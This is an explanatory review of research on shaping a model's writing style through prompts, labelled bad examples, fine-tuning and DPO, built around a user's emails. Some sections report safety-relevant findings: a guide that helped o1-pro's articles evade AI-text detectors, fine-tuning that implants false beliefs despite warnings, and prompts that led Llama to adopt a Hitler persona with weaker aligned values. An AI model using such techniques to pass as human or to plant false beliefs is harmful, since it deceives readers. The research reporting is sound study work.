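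Fine-tuning did not obviously work better for authors with more text, although the totals ranged from 0.89 million to 10.9 million tokens. This doesn't show that training on the prompt's 20 excerpts would have worked, because nobody trained a model on so little. The experiment compares a short prompt with a large training set, so the result could be due to the number of examples as well as to whether they were in the prompt or the training data.

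The prompt was also an ordinary few-shot prompt. The printed example, for imitating Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, tells the model to observe the author's style "very carefully", lists features of that style, and describes the passage to write. It names nothing to avoid and shows no bad examples. Adding a first attempt by GPT-4o to the prompt, labelled as bad, would have tested Sam's method and might have closed some of the gap.

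The fine-tuning used no bad examples either, so GPT-4o could lose its usual style by training on whole books alone. The reversal therefore supports training on good examples, but it isn't evidence that synthetic negatives are necessary.

The fine-tuned result also rests on few texts. Each of the 30 models contributed one excerpt, which readers compared with three human ones. The statistical analysis accounts for the same reader judging many pairs, but not for the repeated use of the same 30 excerpts. The result was still consistent across authors. Across all readers, most of them general readers, the model's excerpt was preferred in more than half of the comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 28 on quality. The exception on style was Tulathimutte, for whom readers preferred the model's excerpt in only 18% of comparisons. He also had the least training text, but a single case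 can't show that this was the cause.

The comparison slightly favoured the fine-tuned models because the researchers fixed problems in their output before anyone judged it. The models sometimes left out part of the required content, and the researchers then generated the text again. The output was also sometimes ungrammatical, so they had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrases. Sam would have to do the same checking, because leaving a fact out of an email is worse than opening it with a dull greeting.

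The follow-up by Chakrabarty and Dhillon uses majority votes to score the same kind of comparison, with three experts or five of 131 general readers deciding each pair, and is not an independent repeat. On quality, experts preferred the human writer in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models, but preferred the model in 62.2% of pairs after fine-tuning. Prompted GPT-4o had a 12% win rate on quality, which fine-tuning multiplied by five. Most of these figures are further from 50% than the individual choices were, as tends to happen with majority voting.

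The follow-up also gives the readers' reasons. General readers praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice and particular images, and quoted the text more often. When the researchers told 21 of the experts that they had sometimes preferred a model's excerpt, a few doubted their own standards. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier text over the more distinctive one. If trained writers start to favour readability when they judge, Sam might too after comparing a few dozen emails.

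All the models in this experiment date from 2024. Newer models may imitate better from a prompt, but their defaults have not obviously weakened, since Qiu and colleagues found that each model's own answers became more repetitive between 2024 and 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and 54% preferred the AI's. That result is close to how general readers in their own study judged prompted text, but it doesn't show what experts would prefer.

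### Clichés and other signs

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the excerpts through Pangram, a detector that estimates whether a model wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of the 30) and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the others.

When experts judged the prompted models' writing, they tended to reject excerpts that scored high on the Pangram detector. But Pangram scored nearly all the human texts close to 0 and nearly all the prompted ones close to 1, so this is almost the same result as the experts' preference for the human writers. It would be more useful to know which features the detector and the experts were both responding to.

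The researchers' main candidate was clichés. They had Claude Opus 4.1 list the clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers separately struck out phrases that they didn't consider clichés. The measure used only phrases that both had kept:

cliché density = 100 × (words in clichés) / (words in the excerpt)

A 400-word excerpt with 12 words in clichés would have a cliché density of 3%. Cliché density correlated with Pangram's detector score at 0.60, and it accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high detector score and rejection by experts. After fine-tuning, that share fell to 1.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

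Clichés were a small part of what experts disliked. Together with two other measured features, they explained only about a quarter of the link. Removing the stock phrases from a prompted excerpt would probably not have won the experts over.

The experts' comments suggest what else was wrong. In one passage, a man comes out to everyone he knows in a single email and is disappointed by how calmly people take it. GPT-4o's prompted version compares the possible subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two of the three experts objected to each comparison. One also complained that the ending explained what the passage had already shown. An expert who read Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz similarly complained that it told readers exactly what to conclude.

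Overexplaining is a choice about what to include, like asking Dana for everything in the stock email, so banning a phrase can't remove it. Fine-tuning seems to have changed such choices as well as the vocabulary, because the experts praised the fine-tuned version of the same passage for its distinctive voice. The 20 excerpts in the prompt had not had that effect, even though their authors presumably did not overexplain.

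### A written list of what to avoid

Chakrabarty's prompt didn't tell the models which habits to drop. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested a prompt that did, using non-fiction articles and readers who were very good at recognising AI prose.

In one study, five people who often used language models for writing or editing read 300 articles, in five rounds of 60, and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles, subtitles and target lengths. The majority vote of the five was wrong about only one article. Four people who rarely used models for writing did about as well as chance, but were nearly as confident as the five.

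Before the last round, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to write down the signs they looked for. They turned these notes into a guide whose sections, on topics such as vocabulary and tone, explained how AI writing differs from human writing and gave examples. They gave the guide to o1-pro, a reasoning model from late 2024, and told it to write articles that a reader following the guide would take for human writing. This is closer to Sam's method than anything in the study of authors, because the prompt described, explained and illustrated the unwanted style.

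The table shows how many of o1-pro's articles each reader or detector identified as AI-generated. The two rounds used different articles, and each round included 30 by o1-pro.

| Reader or detector | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 96.7% | 100% |
| Average of the five experts | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 76.7% | 46.7% |
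| Fast-DetectGPT | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| Binoculars | 73.3% | 6.7% |

The guide clearly changed the writing. Several detectors that had caught most of the articles now missed most of them, and the experts became less sure of their answers. When the experts were right, they mentioned vocabulary in 42.3% of their explanations, down from 57.1%. But as a group they still identified every model-written article and mistook no human-written ones for a model's.

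They did so partly by noticing new signs. The model had stopped using the listed words but used odd ones instead, writing that wheat "stores" a lineage and that genes are "honed". It also used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do. Models that avoided ketchup similarly chose mustard, but this model had pages of guidance.

The five experts noticed different things. One identified only 17% of the articles o1-pro wrote without the guide, and none of those it wrote with it. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both often. The guide might therefore fully satisfy one user without making another any less annoyed.

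Russell and colleagues asked experts who wrote each article, not which article was better, so a reader could identify o1-pro's work and still enjoy it. Some of the signs had nothing to do with style. Journalists interview the people they quote, but the model had only a headline and had to invent its quotations, and the experts often noticed that every speaker sounded alike. A list of habits could not have fixed this, because it would not have supplied real interviews. Sam's request to Dana involves only facts that Sam provides, so this problem wouldn't arise.

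The guide also described human writing in general, whereas Sam's emails show how one person writes. A model can follow every rule in such a guide without sounding like anyone in particular. Examples might have shown the model what the rules left out, but the researchers did not give o1-pro any complete articles to imitate.

Another of their tests suggests why the list fell short. They gave GPT-4o the guide and asked it to judge whether a person or an AI had written each article. It identified all of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written and up to 87% of those o1-pro wrote without the guide, but only one of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with it. People could still tell that those 30 articles were AI-written. A model that checks its draft against a list can remove a forbidden word, but it may have no way of finding faults the list doesn't name.

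Pangram still caught 90% of the articles produced with the guide, but in the study of authors it caught only 3% of the excerpts produced after fine-tuning on an author's books. The texts, models and amounts of data all differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the idea that a long written description removes the signs people can name, while training on a large body of text removes many that they can't.

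### Whether more examples help

If description is not enough, Sam could add more emails. The Bayesian account predicts that each good example will add less than the one before. In the tests described so far, the point of diminishing returns ranged from four examples to 30, so Sam can't rely on a single number. The study of authors used 20 excerpts, which is within that range, so adding more might not have helped the prompted models much.

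How a method uses the examples may matter as much as their number. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* tested two 8-billion-parameter models on writing paper titles, writing news headlines and rewriting tweets, each in the style of a particular author. One of the methods it compared put five of the author's texts in the prompt.

The paper's own method takes an author's texts and corrects the model's predictions directly, without changing any weights. For each word-piece in the author's text, it calculates a residual:

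residual = what the author wrote − what the model predicted

Suppose that Sam's email to Dana continues with "if" after the name, and that the model had given "if" a probability of 2% and "I" a probability of 60%. The residual is then +0.98 for "if" and −0.60 for "I". When the model writes to Tom, the method adds the residuals from Sam's emails to the model's raw scores for the next word-piece:

new scores = old scores + η · (sum of M · residual over all positions in Sam's emails)

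η sets the size of the correction, and M sets how much a correction at one position in Sam's emails affects the current position in the email to Tom. To estimate M, the method runs the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off. If the predictions at the two positions tend to shift together, the model is treating the positions alike, and the correction carries over. A correction to the opening of one email would probably affect the opening of another, but not the part about the budget.

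A residual works like a contrastive pair for a single word-piece. It compares what Sam wrote with what the model would have written, whereas an ordinary few-shot prompt contains only what Sam wrote. The paper makes the related point that prompting conditions the model on the author's examples without calculating how the model's prediction differs from them.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores averaged over the three tasks. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with what the author wrote.

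| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five excerpts in the prompt | 0.271 | 0.198 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.259 |
| Weightless fine-tuning | 0.335 | 0.287 |

With the weightless method, more text helped. Halving the author's writing lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.335 to 0.309, and cutting it to a quarter lowered the score to 0.288. Supervised fine-tuning also improved with more data and more passes. For paper titles, its main run made 40 passes over 50 examples, while the prompt had five examples. As in the study of authors, part of fine-tuning's lead may come from the larger amount of text.

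ROUGE-1 is a poor measure of style, since a title can share many words with the real one simply because they cover the same topic. The differences were also uneven. On news headlines with Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning scored only slightly higher than the prompt (0.114 against 0.105). When two people judged 50 pairs for style, they preferred the method that leaves the model's weights unchanged to fine-tuning in 31, which is not clearly better than chance.

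Still, the result gives Sam another reason to put the model's own attempts beside the good emails. It doesn't show whether a model can use the difference when it is given as labelled text instead of as arithmetic on the model's scores, but TICL's results suggest that some large models can, at least a little.

### Whether the effect lasts

In most of these experiments, the model wrote one text per prompt. Sam is more likely to paste the examples into a chat and then ask for emails all morning, with other questions in between.

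*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow a preference that a user stated early in a conversation when, after unrelated exchanges, the user asks a question to which it applies. The test had 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions on 20 topics, and conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Without any reminder, most of the ten models respected the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten exchanges, or about 3,000 tokens. Better prompts and a search through the earlier conversation helped, but the models still did worse as conversations grew longer. Fine-tuning on the task improved them considerably.

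That is a steep decline over a short distance, although the models are now old and the test differs from Sam's case. A stated preference is a single remark, which a model can easily fail to connect with a later question. Sam's examples take up much more of the conversation and have the same form as the next request, so the model is more likely to use them.

In a long conversation, every email the model writes becomes an example for the next one. If the model writes to Tom in Sam's manner, that email reinforces Sam's examples. If it slips back into "I hope this email finds you well" and Sam lets it pass, the conversation now contains an unlabelled stock email, closer to the next request than Sam's examples are. Priming would then favour another stock email. The earlier results on priming suggest, though they don't show, that slips will tend to multiply unless Sam corrects them.

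The effect of fine-tuning doesn't depend on examples in the conversation, so it doesn't weaken as they get further back. Fine-tuning also handled follow-up questions better than prompting in a comparison by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues. Sam can get part of the same benefit with less effort by starting a new conversation for each email, or by having software insert the examples just before every request. The examples are then always recent, and the model has no earlier mistakes to copy.

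## What training on labelled bad examples teaches

The lasting effect of fine-tuning helps Sam only if the model learns the right lesson. The simplest way to fine-tune a model would be to train it on pages like the one Sam already has for the prompt, which contains two emails, their labels and a reason. But the label "low-rated" may have almost no effect in training data, even though in a prompt it generally steers at least the larger models away from the stock email.

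### Documents that call their own claims false

In *Negation Neglect* (2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues found such a failure with false statements. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that described each claim as true. They then added several sentences to the start and end of every document, warning that the story was fabricated.

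A separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was fine-tuned for each claim and then asked 50 questions about that claim. The belief rate is the share of those answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

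In training, the warnings lowered belief by less than 4 points. The model mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings. Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, other qualifications failed too, such as labelling the story as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true. Belief rose from 12.0% to over 97% in every case.

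Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to accept a false statement in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), every model had a false statement in its prompt, and users then challenged that statement. The original model held to it in 0.6% of conversations, and fine-tuned models did so in 47–55%.

The position of the negation mattered more than the number of warnings. The belief rate was 0% when documents put the negation inside the claim ("Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold") instead of telling the story and negating it elsewhere. It was 7% for the other claim that Mayne and colleagues tested this way, that an invented man was a dentist. The model correctly answered open questions about him, but still wrote "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence. Leaving words about dentistry out of the loss reduced the rate to 1.6%, so the remaining error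 looks like priming stored in the weights. Adding the real winner's name to the warnings also helped, but belief still reached 39.9%.

This is partly because ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every word-piece in a document, including those in a false story that follows a warning. A model that imitates the story therefore repeats a false claim, unless the denial is in the sentence itself, as in "did not win". But the model also learned to predict the warnings, so imitation alone doesn't explain why it asserted the claim when asked.

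Mayne and colleagues propose that training favours solutions in which the model treats a claim as true, even when the documents warn that it is false. To test this, they trained a model on documents about an invented eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, with repeated warnings that the claim was false. They also included 150 questions with answers that did not accept the claim. The model denied the eruption, and it learned to predict the documents as well as it had without those answers. When the researchers continued training on the documents alone, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. A model can therefore learn the documents and still treat the claim as false, but ordinary training doesn't preserve this behaviour. The researchers leave open why training has this bias.

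The finding can't hold for all training, since models learn from ordinary text that Harry Potter is fictional. But many web pages discuss the books as books, which is closer to negating a claim in the sentence that states it than to putting a warning at the top of the document. The experiments also trained adapters on documents about a single claim, whereas a model's original training mixes a vast range of subjects.

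### Warnings about behaviour

Sam wants to change how a model writes, not what it believes. Mayne and colleagues ran a test closer to this goal, using conversations in which an assistant behaved badly. Each conversation began with a warning that the model should not produce responses like those that followed. After training on them, Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often as it did after training on bad conversations without the warning. The effect was strongest on questions similar to the training conversations, and it did not appear in every model.

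A comparable label did work in a prompt. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues put eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports in the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked it about other subjects. The model gave harmful answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the prompt presented the eight answers as the assistant's own than when it presented them as documents to consult. Labelling them as negative examples also stopped the harmful behaviour from spreading to other subjects. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such difference between the two presentations.

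Gemini's response depended on whether the prompt called for continuing the bad answers. An instruction to keep the same style raised the harmful share from 0% to 68%, even when the answers appeared as documents. Sam's prompt ends with "Top-rated email:", which cues the model to continue only the good examples. A closing line such as "write in the style above" would be riskier, because the stock email is above too. Sam's label is also harder to make effective, because it contradicts the model's training, while a negative label on reckless advice agrees with it.

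Nobody appears to have trained a model on pages like Sam's. The damage might be smaller than with the false claims, because the stock email is the model's own output. Training a model to imitate samples of its own writing has no effect on average at the first step, because the updates from different samples cancel out. The stock style would probably stay about as strong as before, while Sam's email would become more likely because it is also in the training text, with the label contributing little.

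### Labels that return when the model writes

An older method successfully trained a model on labelled bad answers. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, joined two answers to the same request into one text, with "Bad" before one and "Good" before the other. They trained the model to predict the answers but not the labels. To get an answer from the trained model, they gave it a request followed by "Good".

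That last step probably explains why the labels worked. The model learned what kind of answer follows each label, and the prompt then included the label for the desired kind. Mayne and colleagues asked their questions without a label, so the prompt didn't indicate which kind of text to produce.

The base models were GPT-J 6B and OPT, both now very old. Seventy-five people compared summaries of Reddit posts by models trained in different ways:

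| Chain of Hindsight compared with | It won | Tie | It lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 57.5% | 22.6% | 19.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | 44.0% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on single answers, each with its label | 42.3% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuning that also penalises bad answers | 61.7% | 17.0% | 21.4% |
| Reinforcement learning from raters' preferences | 45.3% | 24.0% | 30.8% |

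The method beat fine-tuning on single labelled answers by nearly as much as it beat fine-tuning on good answers alone. This suggests that most of the benefit came from showing the two answers together, not from the labels. Replacing the bare labels with phrases such as "a worse summary" made little difference, with 74.3% of comparisons tied. Those phrases came from templates and gave no specific reasons, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of an explanation like Sam's.

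Chain of Hindsight trained on hundreds of thousands of rated pairs, and for the smallest models it did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning. Because good and bad answers are often alike, a model could also predict the second answer in a pair by copying the first. To discourage this, the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier text during training.

Sam could also leave the bad email out of the loss. In a short experiment outside their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the false claim in the user's message and trained only on the document that followed. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, presumably because it could take the claim from the message without storing it in the weights. *Chain of Hindsight* and this result both suggest a training record with the request and the labelled stock email in the prompt, and a loss on Sam's email alone. But that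 would teach the model to use labelled pairs, and Sam would still have to supply one each time.

It is not settled when trained behaviour carries over to other contexts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites some studies in which describing a trait in the training prompt reduced that trait elsewhere, and others in which trained behaviour spread well beyond its training context.

### The minus sign

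Preference optimisation applies the label through the loss function, so it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the words "good" and "bad". In the DPO loss, the log probability of the bad answer has the opposite sign to that of the good one, so training pushes it down instead of up.

Penalising bad answers during fine-tuning does not guarantee good writing. In the Chain of Hindsight comparison, a model fine-tuned this way did about as badly as the base model.

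A second pair comes from the email to Tom. Sam prefers "Tom, the budget is the only part of Friday's call you need. It's at nine now." The rejected version is "Tom, Friday's call is at nine now. The budget is the only part you need." The two share nearly all their words but put different information first. The log probabilities are again invented, and β is again 0.1.

| | Log probability before training | Log probability after some training | Change |
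|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred email | −50 | −60 | −10 |
| Rejected email | −45 | −85 | −40 |

The margin is 0.1 × (−10) − 0.1 × (−40) = 3, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049. The loss was the same in the first worked pair, where Sam's email had become more likely, but here the email Sam wants has become about 22,000 times less likely. Both emails have lost probability to other texts, and the loss does not depend on whether those texts are better or worse.

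In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the texts that gain probability are as good as the preferred answer, and catastrophic if those texts are much worse.

### Why similar answers fall together

Both emails depend on the same weights. Let g⁺ be the direction in which a change of weights raises the preferred answer's log probability fastest, and g⁻ the same for the rejected answer. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) sets out, a DPO step moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻. For a small step, the changes are proportional to

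change in log p(y⁺) ∝ g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻

change in log p(y⁻) ∝ g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻

The product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much the two directions overlap. Suppose g⁺·g⁺ is 4 and g⁻·g⁻ is 16. With an overlap of 1, the preferred answer gains 3 units and the rejected one loses 15. With an overlap of 6, the preferred answer loses 2 units and the rejected one loses 10, so the margin between them still grows.

Razin and colleagues derived a score of the same form from the model's internal representations of the two answers. The score is the preferred answer's overlap with the rejected one minus its overlap with itself. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred answers' probability fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall, so answers with similar wording do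 not always have similar internal representations.

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer much less likely, even when both answers are single words. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the training made some refusals less likely.

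This creates a conflict between Sam's two methods. The most informative bad email for a prompt matches the good one in everything except the point at issue, but training on such a pair with DPO may teach the model to write neither. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) offers some support for this. On extracting information from patients' writing, a task with nearly identical answers, DPO scored 70.2%, below supervised fine-tuning at about 77%.

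Sam's original pair may also cause displacement. Among the high-scoring pairs that Razin and colleagues examined, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one, as the stock email is in Sam's pair. But displacement may often be harmless in general writing, where many other answers are as good as the preferred one. DITTO's results show that DPO can bring a model closer to an author's style.

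### Attempts to prevent displacement

One remedy is to leave out the risky pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Filtering worked better than the common alternative, which adds a supervised term to the loss to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling. But it requires many pairs, and Sam has too few to keep only 5% of them.

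Even when the supervised term keeps the preferred answers from becoming less likely, the model can still learn mainly what to avoid. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with such a term on 549 pairs about company filings. The preferred answers stayed roughly as likely as before, and over 96% of the margin between preferred and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy at extracting facts barely changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task none of the pairs covered, fell by 30 points.

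Yuan suggests that the cause may be a mismatch between the pairs, most of which favoured long answers, and the sorting task, which required only a label. The study didn't include a run without the supervised term, so it can't show which part of the training caused the damage. Training with DITTO had a similar side effect, a loss of coding ability, so testing a fine-tuned model only on emails would miss some of the effects of its training.

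Other remedies change the loss itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proposed SquaredPO, which increases β for an answer as its probability falls, and so keeps the model closer to the reference model on that answer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the original model.

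| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass. Under SquaredPO, only 4.2% did, although preferred summaries still became less likely overall. SquaredPO prevented harm from long training, but a win rate of 51% means the trained model was hardly better than the one it started from.

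Other comparisons give no clear winner. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested variants of DPO on school arithmetic with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPO-Positive, which penalises a fall in the preferred answer's probability, scored 53.6% and plain DPO 49.8%, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of variants. On the patients' texts, DPO-Positive did better than DPO but worse than supervised fine-tuning. The easiest precaution is to measure the probability of the good answers before and after training, since a falling loss doesn't show whether they have become more likely.

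### How far the lesson carries

Even if training avoids these faults and the model learns to write Sam's email to Dana, Sam still needs it to apply the lesson to emails to Tom, and later to a client or a supplier. Two controlled studies compared how well prompting and fine-tuning generalize to new cases, but both used only good examples.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, supplied either in its prompt or as training data. One set introduced fictional celebrities by name and then described them. When given a description and asked for the name, the model was almost always right with the facts in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it chose other names that had followed descriptions in the training data. Prompting also did better on simple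 syllogisms in nonsense words, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

However, fine-tuned models got some reversals right when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge, and prompting hardly helped when the model had learned only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

Lampinen and colleagues also closed the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. They put the facts in a model's prompt, had it write out the reversals and other implications, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning then did as well as prompting, and sometimes better. Sam could try the same with emails by putting the pairs in a model's prompt, having it answer many varied requests, and fine-tuning on the answers Sam judges good. The study tested facts and simple procedures, so whether this would work for a personal style is unknown.

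Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result with patterns. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars and gave 18 open base models the same strings, either as training data or in a prompt. They then scored each model on how reliably it gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

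With enough strings, such as 512, fine-tuning raised every model's score above 0.99. Prompting usually did worse, and its scores varied by model. When prompted with up to 32 examples, Qwen models averaged 0.78 and Llama 3 models 0.59. Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar affected prompting much more than fine-tuning. When the researchers changed the grammar's rules after the learning stage, the two methods did equally well, and both handled only the smallest change. They may not do equally well on emails, because fine-tuning generalised better on a dataset of ordinary English. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may learn more from a prompt.

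The celebrity test required a model to use a fact in a new way, while the grammar test required it to recognise more of the same pattern. Sam's preferences involve both. Short sentences and a dry tone are a pattern, which fine-tuning on enough emails should teach well. To open with the least the reader has to do, the model must work out what that is for each request. A prompt may help the model apply that rule to new requests better than fine-tuning would, particularly if the prompt states the rule. This is an inference from studies of facts and symbols, but it would explain how a fine-tuned model could sound like Sam and still tell Tom the time first.

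### Effects on unrelated subjects

A model can also generalise too broadly from examples. In 2026 Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled prompts with harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and first-person answers that never named him. After about six of these facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its answers to unrelated questions also became less consistent with an assistant's proper values. On a scale from 0 to 100 for this consistency, its score on five such questions fell from about 92 to 53 after around ten facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from about 91 to 74.

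The same approach partly worked with American presidents and the Terminator. It failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on those lists changed unrelated behaviour. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can produce such a change only when the examples point to a character the model already knows well. The rise in identification followed the belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues, which fits that explanation.

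No model has prior information about Sam, so a few emails are unlikely to produce a complete new character. The emails might instead evoke a familiar type, such as a brusque manager, along with that type's other habits. Sam could check for this by asking for something unlike the examples, such as a thank-you note.

Formatting can limit how far a behaviour spreads. When the prompt mixed facts about Hitler inside special tags with ordinary assistant answers outside them, the model took on his persona mainly when the new question also had the tags. Sam's headings might similarly separate emails from other tasks.

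Berczi and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could undo such a change once it was in the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled its prompt with normal assistant answers. The prompt recovered 68% of the lost score on unrelated questions after two passes of training, but only 14% after five. If Sam's examples teach the wrong lesson, Sam can delete them from a prompt, but may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model after fine-tuning.
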